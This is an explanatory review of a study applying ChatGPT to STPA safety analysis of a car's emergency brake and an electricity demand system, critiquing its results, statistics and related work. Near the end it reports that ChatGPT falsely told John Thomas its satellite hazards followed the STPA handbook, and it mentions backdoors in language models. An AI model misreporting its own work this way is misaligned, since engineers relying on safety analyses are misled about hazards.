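# Using ChatGPT for STPA safety analysis: the study by Yi Qi, Xingyu Zhao, Siddartha Khastgir and Xiaowei Huang

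## How STPA works and why the authors tried ChatGPT on it

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, asked whether engineers can use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to analyse safety-critical systems. They used OpenAI's ChatGPT to apply an established method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to a car's automatic emergency brake and a scheme for managing electricity demand. They concluded that ChatGPT is too unreliable to do the work without human experts, but that experts who work closely with it may do better than experts alone.

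### The five steps of STPA

STPA is a form of hazard analysis, in which a team works out how a system could cause harm, ideally early enough to change the design. Older techniques mostly break the system into parts, ask how each part might fail, and trace how those failures could combine to cause an accident. This works fairly well for electromechanical equipment but less well for software-heavy systems, where an accident can happen even when every part does what its designers specified.

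Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the example of the Mars Polar Lander in their STPA handbook. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs signalled a landing. The legs normally produced false signals as they unfolded, but nobody had written this into the software requirements. The engines stopped while the craft was still 40 metres above the surface, and it is hard to say which component failed.

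STPA treats safety as a control problem. A controller (a person or a machine) gives commands, something else carries them out, and the controller receives feedback about the result. The analyst looks for commands that would be dangerous and the circumstances that would make them so. Qi and colleagues divide the analysis into five steps.

The analyst first defines losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that stakeholders will not accept, such as injury or damage; Qi and colleagues also call it an accident. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the conditions around the system are bad enough. For an emergency brake, the loss might be an injury to a road user, and the hazard might be that the car does not keep a safe distance from what is in front of it. Under Leveson and Thomas's definition, "brake failure" is a possible cause of that hazard rather than a hazard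 itself. An analyst who writes down causes this early can easily overlook others.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, which Qi and colleagues call the control loop structure. Commands run down the page and feedback runs up. In a very simple diagram for the brake, a controller sends a brake command to the brakes, and sensors send back the car's speed and its distance from objects ahead. A fuller version would include the driver. The diagram shows control relationships rather than physical wiring, and an arrow for a command does not guarantee that the command will be carried out.

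In the third step, on which most of the study rests, the analyst takes each command in the diagram and asks how it could become an unsafe control action (UCA), meaning a command that leads to a hazard in some particular context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types:

- The controller does not give the command, and its absence creates a hazard.
- The controller gives the command, and the command itself creates a hazard.
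- The controller gives a command that could have been safe, but too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command stops too soon or lasts too long. This type applies only to commands with a duration, such as sustained braking.

They say these types cover every possibility. For example, a brake command that is too weak counts as a command that creates a hazard when given.

A complete UCA also has five parts. An example for the emergency brake, modelled on the aircraft-brake example in the handbook, could look like this:

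| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | The emergency brake controller |
| Type | does not give |
| Control action | the brake command |
| Context | while the car is closing on a stationary vehicle and the driver is not braking |
| Link to hazards | The car does not keep a safe distance from what is in front of it |

Analysts most need to get the context right. "The controller does not brake" is not yet a finding, because on an empty road the driver doesn't want it to brake. Leveson and Thomas warn against writing the result in place of the context, as in a brake command "resulting in a collision". Without the context, an analyst can hardly work out causes or requirements.

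In the fourth step, the analyst writes causal scenarios, which describe how the unsafe control action could come about. For example, the radar might detect the stationary vehicle when the camera does not, and the software might discard the radar signal as noise and proceed as if the road were clear. Alternatively, the controller might lose power. Leveson and Thomas also include cases in which the controller sends the right command but the brakes do not respond.

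The fifth step turns the unsafe control actions and scenarios into safety requirements. The analyst gets some of these by inverting an unsafe control action. For example, the controller must give the brake command whenever the car is closing on a stationary vehicle and the driver is not braking. The scenario about the radar and the camera leads to a more specific requirement for what the software must do when its sensors disagree.

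Leveson and Thomas themselves count four steps, though the difference is mostly in how they divide the work. They have no separate step for requirements because the analyst derives some at every stage, from the hazards, the unsafe control actions and the scenarios.

### The two systems and their baselines

To judge ChatGPT's output, Qi and colleagues compared it with two analyses that human experts had already published.

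The STPA of the emergency brake comes from Sun, Li and Zio (2021), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*. They did it as part of comparing how well the four hazard analysis methods suit autonomous vehicles. The brake system uses sensors to detect objects on the road, warns the driver of a collision risk, and applies partial or full braking by itself.

As Qi and colleagues reproduce it, the analysis has two losses, damage to property and harm to people. It has two hazards: missing, faulty or misused braking, and sensor signals that are inadequate, inaccurate, late or absent. (The table in the paper labels both of them H1. The second should presumably be H2, since the unsafe control actions refer to an H2.) For the command to apply the brakes, the experts found four unsafe control actions:

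1. There is no brake command, which gives rise to a hazard.
2. The system gives the brake command inadequately when there is no risk of collision.
3. The brake command comes too late, so that braking is insufficient and a crash may follow.
4. Braking lasts too long or too short a time.

These correspond to the four types in the handbook, but they leave out parts of the five-part form. Only the entry about braking without a collision risk states a context, and none names the controller. The two hazards also look more like what Leveson and Thomas would call causes. A baseline this general is easy to match and easy to exceed. An analyst who splits "no brake command" into several specific situations will have a longer list without necessarily having identified anything new.

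The other system comes from electricity demand-side management, in which a grid operator tries to change when and how much people consume instead of only adding supply. The baseline is a 2018 presentation by Stylianos Karatzas and Athanasios Chassiakos of the University of Patras. Their later paper, *System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Hazard Analysis in Complex Systems* (2020), describes such a system in detail. A module called admission control accepts or rejects each household appliance's request to run. A load balancer uses a load forecaster to reschedule the rejected requests. A demand/response manager communicates with the grid operator and requests extra capacity when the appliances need it.

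STPA also covers losses other than injury, which here are power shortages, lost customers and lost grid equipment. The hazards are that the grid cannot meet unexpected demand, cannot satisfy local demand, or cannot keep customers as comfortable as they wish.

Qi and colleagues list six unsafe control actions for the request for extra capacity. For example, the manager may ask for more than the appliances require, ask too late, or stop asking while the overload continues. One entry, that the manager does not pass on capacity limits after they have changed, looks out of place. In their 2020 article, Karatzas and Chassiakos list it under the command that provides the limits. Their corresponding entry for extra capacity is that the manager does not ask for it when there are more loads to cover. Either the 2018 presentation differed or the line was misplaced in copying. The discrepancy is small,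 but it affects any count of matches against this baseline.

Neither comparison goes beyond the third step. Qi and colleagues leave out causal scenarios and safety requirements for both systems, explaining that the published brake analysis does not include them. Expert scenarios existed by 2020 for at least the electricity system.

### Why a language model might help

Qi and colleagues wanted to address two difficulties with STPA. First, the analyst has to consider how all the parts of a system interact, and a modern system may combine hardware, software, human operators and machine-learning components. Second, every step relies on the judgement of experts who know the system and its surroundings, and their opinions can make the results inconsistent or biased. The authors hoped that a language model could help analysts work through complicated systems and make the analysis more objective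 by adding a broader base of knowledge.

Qi and colleagues don't argue enough for their hope about objectivity. A model that has learned from human writing may well repeat the common omissions in that writing. In the study, human experts also decide which of ChatGPT's answers are correct, so some of the subjectivity moves from writing the list to marking it. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' backgrounds can bias the marking, and they had two independent teams check the results.

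They also sort risks into four groups by who knows of them. The first word of each group's name refers to general knowledge, which they take the language model to represent, and the second refers to the safety analyst's knowledge.

| | The analyst knows of the risk | The analyst does not |
|---|---|---|
| **General knowledge covers it** | Known-known: common hazards, which existing standards and testing methods address | Known-unknown: documented risks that an analyst overlooks in a particular case |
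| **General knowledge does not** | Unknown-known: risks too new or too specific to one application, which analysts must study case by case | Unknown-unknown: risks that neither has recognised |

The case for ChatGPT rests on the known-unknown group, where a team forgets something that is in the standards or the academic literature and the model can supply it. Experts extend what people know about new and specialised risks. The authors' larger aim is for ChatGPT and experts together to reduce the set of risks that neither covers.

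This is a reasonable way to divide the labour, but it assumes that a model will produce what the literature contains. A model can omit a well-documented risk or describe one that makes no sense for the system. The diagram has no place for these false alarms, although the authors count them in their experiments. The division also conflicts somewhat with the first motive. Machine-learning components help make modern systems so complex, yet the authors use risks from AI and machine learning as their example of risks too new for general knowledge. Under their scheme, a language model would therefore help least with some of the parts that analysts find hardest.

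### The authors and the versions of the paper

Yi Qi and Xiaowei Huang are computer scientists at the University of Liverpool. Siddartha Khastgir works at WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, and Xingyu Zhao has posts at both universities. They knew the method well. Qi, Zhao and Huang had co-written a survey of STPA for systems with learning components, and Khastgir had published work on test scenarios for automated driving with John Thomas, co-author of the STPA handbook.

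Version 1 of the paper, from April 2023, was by Qi, Zhao and Huang and covered all five steps for one system, the emergency brake. By version 3, in December, Khastgir had joined, and the authors had added the electricity system and the statistical tests but dropped the last two steps. *Machine Learning with Applications* published the paper in 2025.

They don't make clear which model they tested. In version 1 they name GPT-3.5. In version 3 they describe GPT-3.5 as the core of ChatGPT and add that ChatGPT now also works with GPT-4. They list testing only one version of ChatGPT as a limitation, but don't say which one. If the brake results carried over from April, it was probably GPT-3.5, but this is a guess. GPT-4 was considerably more capable, so the omission makes the results harder to interpret and repeat.

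Qi and colleagues call their work, to the best of their knowledge, the first attempt to use large language models in safety analysis. It was certainly among the first, but Diemert and Weber (2023) had posted a similar experiment, *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, which used ChatGPT and STPA on a water heater. It appeared on 25 March 2023, nine days before version 1 of Qi and colleagues' paper. The short gap makes the original claim easy to excuse, but Qi and colleagues repeated it in December, still without citing Diemert and Weber.

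## Three ways of working with ChatGPT and what each one found

Qi and colleagues tried three ways of dividing the analysis between ChatGPT and a team of safety experts. These differ in how often the experts prompt ChatGPT and whether anyone corrects its answers along the way.

In one-off simplex, the experts send ChatGPT a single message that names the system and asks for an STPA. They don't explain the method, so ChatGPT supplies the steps as well as the results. It returns the whole analysis, and nobody revises it. People would use ChatGPT this way if they trusted it completely.

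In recurring simplex, the experts name the system and the method, then ask ChatGPT for each of STPA's five steps in turn. For the third step, for example, they ask for the unsafe control actions of the braking module. They go on to the next question without examining the last answer. A full analysis takes five or six exchanges, depending on whether the opening message counts separately.

Recurring duplex follows the same sequence, but the experts study each answer, revise it using their own knowledge of the system, and base the next question on the revision. This again takes five or six exchanges, though the runs reported in version 3 were shorter because they stopped after the third step. The appendix gives ChatGPT's answers and the experts' revisions separately, so readers can see who contributed what.

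Qi and colleagues rated the schemes on a list of attributes that they adapted from Sun and Li, whose article is the source of the brake baseline:

| | One-off simplex | Recurring simplex | Recurring duplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazards identified** | Partially | Partially | Comprehensively |
| **Causes identified** | Partially | Partially | Comprehensively |
| **Skills required** | None | Few | Many |
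| **Time cost** | Low | Low | High |
| **Difficulty** | Low | Low | High |

These ratings are the authors' own judgements. They mention estimating the time each experiment took but give no figures, so a reader can't tell whether "high" means an extra hour or an extra week. The ratings are also the same as in version 1, although version 3 no longer includes the step that looks for causes. Either the authors carried that row over from April or they now count unsafe control actions as causes.

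The rating of "none" for skills in one-off simplex is a little misleading. Anyone can send the request, but a user needs some knowledge of STPA and brakes to notice what is missing from the reply.

### Results for the emergency brake

Qi and colleagues use Venn diagrams to summarise the unsafe control actions found with each scheme. They report that one-off simplex finds some new actions but misses some in the baseline, while both recurring schemes find all the baseline actions and more, and recurring duplex finds the most. The exchanges in their appendix are less favourable.

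The one-off simplex scheme matches two of the four unsafe control actions in the brake baseline. One of the two it misses is braking for too long or too short a time, so Qi and colleagues leave the scheme out when they compare causes for that action in version 1.

Recurring simplex matches three of the baseline results but misses the case in which there is no brake command. This gap is serious because failing to brake is the most obvious way an emergency brake can be dangerous. The omission also contradicts the claim that this scheme found everything in the baseline. The authors' rating of "partially" fits the appendix better.

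In recurring duplex, ChatGPT's own answer again matches three. The experts' revision then supplies the fourth:

| Baseline | ChatGPT's own answer | The experts' revision |
|---|---|---|
| No brake command | No match | The braking module malfunctions and does not brake at all |
| Braking without a collision risk | The system misidentifies an object and brakes unnecessarily | The same item, plus a system so sensitive that it brakes too often |
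| Braking too late | Braking starts after a delay | The same item |
| Braking too long or too short | The brakes stay on after the danger has passed; the force is too great or too small | The force is too great or too small |

Qi and colleagues conclude that the revision covers all four. For the missing brake command they cite item (d) in the revised list, but that item describes the opposite problem, braking unnecessarily after misidentifying an obstacle. The closest match is item (a), "Braking Failure", though it is a loose one because it describes a braking module that malfunctions rather than a controller that gives no command. Perhaps the letters come from an earlier ordering of the list.

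The last row is also doubtful. The authors match braking for too long or too short a time to the item about the wrong amount of force, but a car can brake with the right force for the wrong length of time. One of ChatGPT's items was closer to the "too long" half. It said the system might not release the brakes after avoiding a collision, so that the car stops unexpectedly and endangers other drivers. The experts dropped this item. If the item about force does not cover duration, their revision gained one baseline item, lost another, and still covers three of the four.

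Some of the experts' edits were clearly right. For example, they removed "over-reliance on braking" from ChatGPT's list. ChatGPT meant that the system might ignore other factors such as road conditions, which is a criticism of the design rather than an unsafe command.

### Results for electricity demand

For the electricity system, the appendix covers the demand/response manager's request for extra capacity, which Qi and colleagues also use to present the baseline. ChatGPT returned ten unsafe control actions in the recurring duplex run, and the experts' revision also has ten, compared with six in the baseline.

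| Baseline | ChatGPT's own answer | The experts' revision |
|---|---|---|
| The manager does not pass on capacity limits after they change | No match | Match, in the baseline's words |
| It asks for more than the appliances require | Match | No clear match |
| It asks for less than they require | Match | No clear match |
| It asks when the appliances can already run | Match | Match |
| It asks too late | Match | Match |
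| It stops asking while the overload continues | No match | No clear match |

By this count, ChatGPT matched four of the six on its own, and the experts' revision matched three. A lenient marker could read "when unnecessary" as including asking for too much, although ChatGPT had listed excessive and insufficient amounts as separate items and the experts left both out.

The revision gains only one baseline item, the apparently misplaced one about capacity limits. Karatzas and Chassiakos's 2020 article instead has an entry about not asking for extra capacity when it is needed, which both ChatGPT's answer and the revision include. Against the 2020 list, ChatGPT alone would match five of the six items, and the revision would still match three.

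This is hard to reconcile with the claim that recurring duplex covers the whole electricity baseline. The appendix contains only some of the exchanges, and the rest are on a project website, so the Venn diagram may draw on other answers. In the printed example, though, the experts made ChatGPT's coverage of the baseline worse.

ChatGPT's extra suggestions are more encouraging. They include:

- asking for capacity too early, which leads to needless adjustments and costs
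- sending inconsistent signals, such as switching rapidly between states, which could confuse equipment or operators
- acting on a request that nobody has authenticated, which could let in an attacker
- assuming that the equipment has acted when it has not confirmed this
- applying the request to the wrong area or the wrong group of consumers.

The baseline for this command doesn't cover security or conflicting signals, and an engineer would probably want to consider both. But not all of these suggestions are new unsafe control actions. A forged request is better described as one reason the grid might receive a request it doesn't need, and an analyst would normally deal with it in the next step, when looking for causes.

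### Do experts do better with ChatGPT?

Qi and colleagues conclude that experts who interact more with ChatGPT may outperform experts working alone. The comparison supports this only weakly, mainly because the experts' revisions sometimes contain the baseline.

Item (h) in the revised electricity list repeats the baseline's sentence about capacity limits word for word. Version 1 has a larger example, a revised list of twelve possible causes of the brakes staying on for too long or too short a time. The first four entries repeat the baseline's causes word for word, and most of the others seem to come from ChatGPT. The authors describe the result as much more comprehensive than the baseline, but a list made by adding ChatGPT's suggestions to the baseline will always cover the baseline, however good or bad the suggestions are.

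The experts also replaced ChatGPT's control structure for the electricity system, which was a generic one with a controller, actuators, sensors and a feedback loop. Their version described the load balancer, the admission controller, the load forecaster and other modules in detail, closely following the system that Karatzas and Chassiakos describe. It was sensible to give ChatGPT this description, since any analyst needs one, but it means that the baseline team had already done much of the second step.

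Qi and colleagues don't say that they kept their experts from seeing the baselines, and the copied passages suggest that the experts had access to them. A fair test would need experts who had not seen the baselines.

It would also need a comparison group. The experts in recurring duplex worked on each system after another team had published an analysis of it, and they spent extra time on every step. No group spent the same extra time without ChatGPT. Some of the new items seem to have come from the experts themselves, since at least two entries in the revised electricity list, on conflicts with user requirements and on failure to override, have no counterpart in ChatGPT's answer. A second team working without ChatGPT might have found these and others.

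The baselines were not meant to be complete. Karatzas and Chassiakos describe their 2020 list of unsafe control actions as "not exhaustive", and Sun and Li applied STPA to the brake as one of four methods they were comparing. Adding to such lists is much easier than outperforming experts who are trying to be complete.

ChatGPT's original answers are better evidence because the experts had not yet edited them. They matched most of the baseline for both commands, and the experts thought several of the additions worth keeping, such as asking for capacity too early or in the wrong place. For the brake's control structure, ChatGPT mentioned that the driver might override the system or switch it off, and the experts' revised structure includes the driver, whom the baseline diagram leaves out. So ChatGPT can point a team to things that a published analysis lacks. The study doesn't show how often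 it would do so for a team working from scratch, or whether the suggestions would be worth the time needed to sort them.

### What the authors noticed about ChatGPT's answers

Qi and colleagues also make eight remarks on how ChatGPT behaved, most of them about failures. The most basic is that it misses unsafe control actions; in one-off simplex, for example, it missed half of those in the brake baseline. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) also found weaknesses in the analyses when later ChatGPT models and Google's Gemini carried out STPA unaided.

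Early errors can also carry over into later steps, because each step of STPA builds on the one before and nobody corrects them in recurring simplex. In version 1, for instance, the brake's control structure from this scheme has no driver. An analyst who relied on that diagram would have no reason to ask what happens when the driver overrides the system or brakes at the same time.

ChatGPT's answers also changed when the experts reworded a question, and even when they repeated it exactly. For example, ChatGPT gave different answers to the same question about the brake's losses and hazards, although this question comes first in both recurring schemes and no earlier steps could have influenced the answers. Qi and colleagues explain that ChatGPT chooses its words from a probability distribution, so the same input can produce different outputs.

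This weakens their ranking of the schemes. They present one set of results for each scheme and system, and the two simplex schemes differ by only one match on the brake. Running one-off simplex again might have closed or widened that gap. One remedy is to ask several times and compare the answers. The STPA tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) includes a voting stage and a layer that validates the model's output.

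Another problem was that ChatGPT could describe a control structure only in text. The experts had to draw the diagram themselves, and two people could draw different diagrams from the same description, for example by placing the feedback arrows differently. Current models, unlike those of 2023, can produce diagrams, though someone still has to check that the arrows are right.

Qi and colleagues found that specific questions got more precise answers. Asking about one step and one command at a time, as in the recurring schemes, kept ChatGPT on topic. All ten of its electricity items concern the request for extra capacity. Later work also suggests that language models can handle parts of STPA well. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) built software that uses them for several STPA tasks and reported high accuracy.

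In their last remark, Qi and colleagues say that interaction leads to fuller answers because ChatGPT acquires knowledge from the experts. Their brake example doesn't really show this. ChatGPT's own answer matched three baseline items in recurring duplex, the same number as in recurring simplex, and the improvement was in the text the experts wrote. The printed question for that step doesn't mention the experts' revised control structure, so it is unclear what ChatGPT had learned from them.

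Correcting ChatGPT doesn't always work. In *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a set of slides hosted by MIT, a user tells ChatGPT to rewrite its hazards for a satellite as hazards of the whole system. ChatGPT replies that it has done so, but its first example is that the satellite's onboard processing unit fails to carry out commands correctly. This is still a component failure, with the word "satellite" added.

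## Whether more system detail or better prompts helped

Qi and colleagues also ran two statistical experiments using recurring duplex, the scheme they rated best. They varied the amount of detail in the control structure in the first and the wording of the question in the second. Both cover only the search for unsafe control actions.

### What the authors measured

For each control action, ChatGPT produced a list of unsafe control actions, and experts marked each item as correct or not. The researchers then measured comprehensiveness, which is the number of correct items, and pertinence, which is the share of items that are correct. If ChatGPT returned ten items and eight were correct, comprehensiveness would be 8 and pertinence 80%.

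Qi and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it is accurate and useful, supports its conclusions with precise and credible reasoning, and contains nothing false, illogical or unrelated. When Diemert and Weber marked ChatGPT's answers about a water heater, they put text that was correct but not useful in a separate category. Such text would presumably fail Qi and colleagues' test, so low pertinence could mean that ChatGPT made mistakes or just that it padded its lists.

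The name "comprehensiveness" also overstates what the score measures, because a count doesn't show what share of the real dangers ChatGPT found. Eight variations on braking too late would score 8, while one good item for each of the four types would score only 4. Measuring the share would have required a full list of the dangers for every command, and the study's baselines were not complete enough for that.

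Qi and colleagues compared the groups with the Tukey-Kramer test, which checks whether the difference between each pair of group averages is larger than the scatter within the groups would explain. Comparing three groups involves three pairs, which gives three chances of a fluke, so the test requires stronger evidence for each pair.

The test also gives an interval for each pair, meaning a range of true differences that would fit the data. An interval that includes zero is not significant, since the data fit an increase, a decrease or no change at all. Its width matters too. A narrow interval around zero suggests that any real difference is small, whereas a wide one means that the experiment could have missed a large difference. The margin on each side of the observed difference is

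(q / √2) × s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where s is the typical scatter within a group, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, and q is a constant that sets how strict the test is. One small group is enough to make the margin wide.

### More detail in the control structure

For the first experiment, Qi and colleagues used control structures at low, medium and high levels of detail for both systems. They took the electricity diagrams from Karatzas and Chassiakos and asked ChatGPT to generate the brake diagrams. Each arrow representing a control action became one trial. Across the two systems, there were 5 trials at low detail, 19 at medium and 30 at high.

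None of the differences was significant:

| Comparison | Correct items per control action (interval) | Pertinence in percentage points (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Medium against low | 0.26 fewer (2.8 fewer to 2.3 more) | 5.3 higher (6.5 lower to 17.1 higher) |
| High against low | 0.33 more (2.1 fewer to 2.8 more) | 2.9 higher (8.4 lower to 14.3 higher) |
| High against medium | 0.60 more (0.9 fewer to 2.1 more) | 2.4 lower (9.3 lower to 4.6 higher) |

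This is weak evidence that detail makes no difference. Going from low to medium detail might lower the number of correct items per command by almost three or raise it by more than two, and the experts' baseline for the brake command has only four items. The published intervals imply that the number of correct items typically varied by about 2.1 between commands in the same group. With that much variation, the study would have needed roughly 90 commands at each level to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of one item.

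It is also unclear how much of the extra detail reached ChatGPT. If the experiment's questions left out the control structure, as the printed ones do, ChatGPT had to rely on whatever came earlier in the conversation, and a null result would be unsurprising.

Diemert and Weber did find that ChatGPT's answers got worse as the system became more complex. They started with a heater, a tank, a thermometer and a controller, then added valves, and then a second feedback loop. The share of incorrect words rose from 11% to 17% to 36%, and each increase was statistically significant. However, their test treated each word as a separate observation, and the words in one answer tend to be right or wrong together. The rise is smaller when counting whole answers: 3 of 6 contained something incorrect for the simplest heater, 14 of 28 for the middle one and 29 of 44 for the most complex. But the average number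 of incorrect words per answer still rose from about 20 to 42 between the last two, so the decline is probably real.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. Diemert and Weber made the system itself more complicated, while Qi and colleagues mostly described the same two systems in more detail. Qi and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT works equally well on simple and complex systems.

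However, more detail means more items for someone to check. Comprehensiveness is an average per command, so if it stays the same, a diagram with six times as many commands produces about six times as many items.

### Three ways of asking

The second experiment used only the electricity system. Its three diagrams contain 38 control actions, and Qi and colleagues asked about each one in three ways, which gave 114 sets of answers.

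They asked first with no prompt guide. They then used a general guide of the kind that people recommend for any subject, which assigns ChatGPT a role and adds instructions about the task and the output. The third form was their own STPA-specific template, built from the parts of an unsafe control action. Here is how the three forms might look for the request for extra capacity, with wording adapted from the authors' examples:

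| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| No guide | Could you help me find unsafe control actions for the request for extra capacity in an electricity demand-side management system? |
| General guide | You are a safety expert. Could you help me find unsafe control actions for the request for extra capacity in an electricity demand-side management system? Please be more specific than in your earlier answers and don't repeat yourself. |
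| STPA-specific guide | Using STPA, the demand/response manager sends a request for extra capacity to the grid operator. List the potential unsafe control actions. Cover every type (given, not given, mistimed, or lasting too short or too long a time), and include the context and the link to hazards. |

This time some of the differences were significant:

| Comparison | Correct items per control action | Pertinence in percentage points |
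|---|---|---|
| General guide against no guide | 1.26 more (p = 0.11) | 3.3 higher (p = 0.17) |
| STPA-specific against no guide | 0.24 fewer (p = 0.92) | 9.2 higher (p < 0.001) |
| STPA-specific against general guide | 1.50 fewer (p = 0.0435) | 6.0 higher (p = 0.0031) |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the prompts had no effect. The authors count anything below 0.05 as significant.

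The STPA-specific prompt gave a higher share of correct items than either the general guide or no guide. It gave 1.5 fewer correct items than the general guide, though this difference is uncertain because its interval runs from almost zero to almost three. It gave a quarter of an item fewer than no guide, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Qi and colleagues had expected the specialised prompt to do better on both measures. They suggest that its constraints made ChatGPT more conservative, so it offered fewer items but a larger share of them were correct. This hypothesis doesn't fit the comparison with no guide especially well, because there the share of correct items rose without a clear fall in their number.

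The results may have other explanations. The template lists the types of unsafe control action, and ChatGPT may have stopped once it had something for each. The general guide calls for more specific answers, which might lead to a longer list. The template also specifies who sends the command and who receives it, which the other two forms leave out. Some of the gain in pertinence may come from these extra facts rather than from the STPA format. A fairer comparison would give ChatGPT the same facts in all three forms.

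A detailed prompt can still produce a long list. Raeisdanaei and colleagues also asked for the five parts of an unsafe control action, but they supplied the losses, the hazards, some examples and an image of the whole control structure. They told the model to produce 50 items, and annotators judged 78% of these correct and useful. They didn't compare this prompt with a looser one, but their approach shows that an analyst can set the format and the length separately.

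### How far to trust the prompt results

The Tukey-Kramer test assumes that the groups are independent, but the same 38 control actions appear under all three prompts. Some actions can probably go wrong in more ways than others, whatever the prompt. A paired analysis would remove that variation by comparing each action with itself across prompts. Leaving it in usually makes the intervals too wide, so this mistake is more likely to have hidden a real effect than created a false one. With a paired analysis, the general guide's 1.26 extra items might have been significant.

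The 38 commands come from three diagrams of one system, and some may be the same command drawn at different levels of detail. If so, the experiment has fewer than 38 separate cases, and its results are less certain than they look.

The finding about fewer correct items is the least robust. The test corrects for comparing three prompts but not for using two measures. A simple correction for the second measure would halve the significance threshold to 0.025. Both pertinence results would still be significant, but the 1.5-item drop would not.

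The marking could also have favoured the STPA-specific prompt. Qi and colleagues used it to ask for a context and a link to hazards, and precise detail and reasoning count towards a correct answer under their definition. An answer in that form might therefore have earned a better mark than the same idea stated briefly. Markers could probably recognise the form too, and the researchers don't describe hiding which prompt produced each answer.

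Qi and colleagues also don't report how often the two teams that checked the results agreed, so a reader can't tell whether a difference of 6 percentage points is large compared with the differences between the teams' marks. Diemert and Weber reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They calculated it after the two reviewers had discussed their marks, so it overstates how well they agreed independently.

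Qi and colleagues list several limits besides the subjectivity of the marking. They tried only one STPA-specific prompt, so the results may reflect its wording rather than specialised prompts in general. Their samples were small, and they studied two systems and one version of ChatGPT, focusing mainly on a single step of STPA. They also say that uncontrolled factors such as tone and politeness may have affected the answers, and they propose randomised controlled trials. The prompt results are more limited than this list suggests, because they did not test the prompts on the brake, one of the two systems.

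The gain in pertinence is therefore the best-supported result of the two experiments, at least for this template, this system and ChatGPT as it was in 2023.

### Fewer wrong items or more right ones

An analyst choosing between the general guide and the STPA-specific one has to weigh wrong items against missing ones. Suppose the general guide produces ten items for a command, of which eight are correct. If the study's average differences hold, the STPA-specific guide would produce about 7.6 items, of which 6.5 are correct. That is roughly one fewer wrong item and 1.5 fewer correct items. Over 38 commands, the analyst would lose 57 correct items, though some might be near-duplicates.

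A wrong item usually wastes some of a reviewer's time, while a missed danger may never get a safety requirement and could remain in the finished product. This favours the general guide for a first search, as long as the team has time to check the results properly. A very long list can tire reviewers, and a false danger they fail to catch can also do harm, for instance if it leads the team to make the brake slower to react. For someone who would otherwise use no guide, the STPA-specific prompt is the easier choice, since it raised pertinence with no clear loss of correct items.

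Analysts can also use both prompts, merge the lists and check the result. Qi and colleagues didn't test this. Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, tested a similar procedure on an earlier part of STPA, finding a system's sensors, controllers and actuators in its description. They compared the models' answers with reference answers. Merging the answers to four differently worded questions raised the share of real components found from 66% to 92%, but the share of listed items that were correct fell from 57% to 17%. When the models then checked each item against the document and voted on it, they found 81% of the components and 74% of the listed items were correct, both better than with a single question. Unsafe control actions are harder to check this way, because a system description rarely states them outright.

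The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* relies less on the prompt. Its software creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type, and the model must either fill the slot or explain why it doesn't apply. This prevents the model from skipping a type, but it can still miss a dangerous context even when every slot is filled.

In the satellite example in *Using ChatGPT for STPA*, coaching helped ChatGPT find some of the items it had missed at first, but it missed others in every round. Analysts should therefore go through the four types of unsafe control action for each command themselves, preferably before they read ChatGPT's list.

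## Can safety analyses written by language models be trusted?

Qi and colleagues call trustworthiness the main concern about using language models for safety analysis. A model needs a lot of good training data, and safety-critical industries may not have enough, so it may give general advice where an engineer needs specifics. There is also no accepted standard for judging how accurate or robust its answers are. The researchers also warn about information leaks and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave on particular inputs. They cite a 2023 survey, led by Huang, of the safety and trustworthiness of language models.

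Qi and his colleagues want safety standards to set out how experts and language models should work together, and regulators to oversee the practice. In version 1 of the paper, they add that the experts would need to know about AI as well as engineering and safety, though they also expect people to learn from working with the model.

Qi and colleagues see the frequent updates to language models as an advantage, because a tool that keeps improving would suit dynamic assurance, in which safety engineers keep reassessing a system after it goes into use. This is only partly convincing, because dynamic assurance has to follow changes in the system, not in the tool used to analyse it. If ChatGPT lists a new danger after an update, engineers can't immediately tell whether the car has become riskier or the model has become better at finding risks. They would at least need to record which model wrote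 each analysis, and Qi and colleagues' paper is unclear about which model wrote its own.

### Thomas's satellite test

In *Using ChatGPT to do STPA* (2024), John Thomas, the MIT researcher who co-wrote the STPA handbook, reports a much worse experience with ChatGPT. In June 2024 he uploaded the handbook and asked for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. ChatGPT kept presenting component failures as hazards of the whole satellite.

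Earlier analyses by people had three hazards for a satellite: it exposes people or sensitive equipment to harmful emissions, it enters an unstable or unrecoverable path, or it can't collect or return its data. After about two hours of coaching, ChatGPT had produced two acceptable hazards, so it still lacked one. Thomas compares this with what a motivated person learning STPA typically needs:

| | Person learning STPA | ChatGPT |
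|---|---|---|
| **Rounds of expert review** | 1 to 3 | 22 |
| **Time to do the work** | 10–20 minutes, after 20–30 minutes of learning | About 120 minutes |
| **Expert's time** | 10–20 minutes | About 120 minutes |

Thomas concludes that ChatGPT took about ten times as long as a person and about ten times as much of the expert's time. The human figures are typical values, not measurements from a control group. The gap narrows when we count everyone's labour. A learner who already knows the method and an expert reviewer spend 20 to 40 minutes between them, so the two hours spent with ChatGPT are three to six times as much human time, which is still a poor result for a tool meant to save work.

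Thomas spent most of the time correcting mistakes. When he explained a mistake in general terms, ChatGPT changed a few words and didn't fix related mistakes. It also stopped applying rules from the handbook, applied them when reminded, and then stopped again. Word-by-word corrections worked, but Thomas had to know the right answer already to give them.

In its answers to Thomas, ChatGPT also wrote that its hazards followed the handbook when they didn't. Thomas worries that people without STPA training would find such results reasonable. Even trained reviewers could miss errors, because they have learned from experience to look for the mistakes people make, and ChatGPT makes different ones. This is a problem for recurring duplex, Qi and colleagues' preferred scheme, which depends on experts catching ChatGPT's errors at every step.

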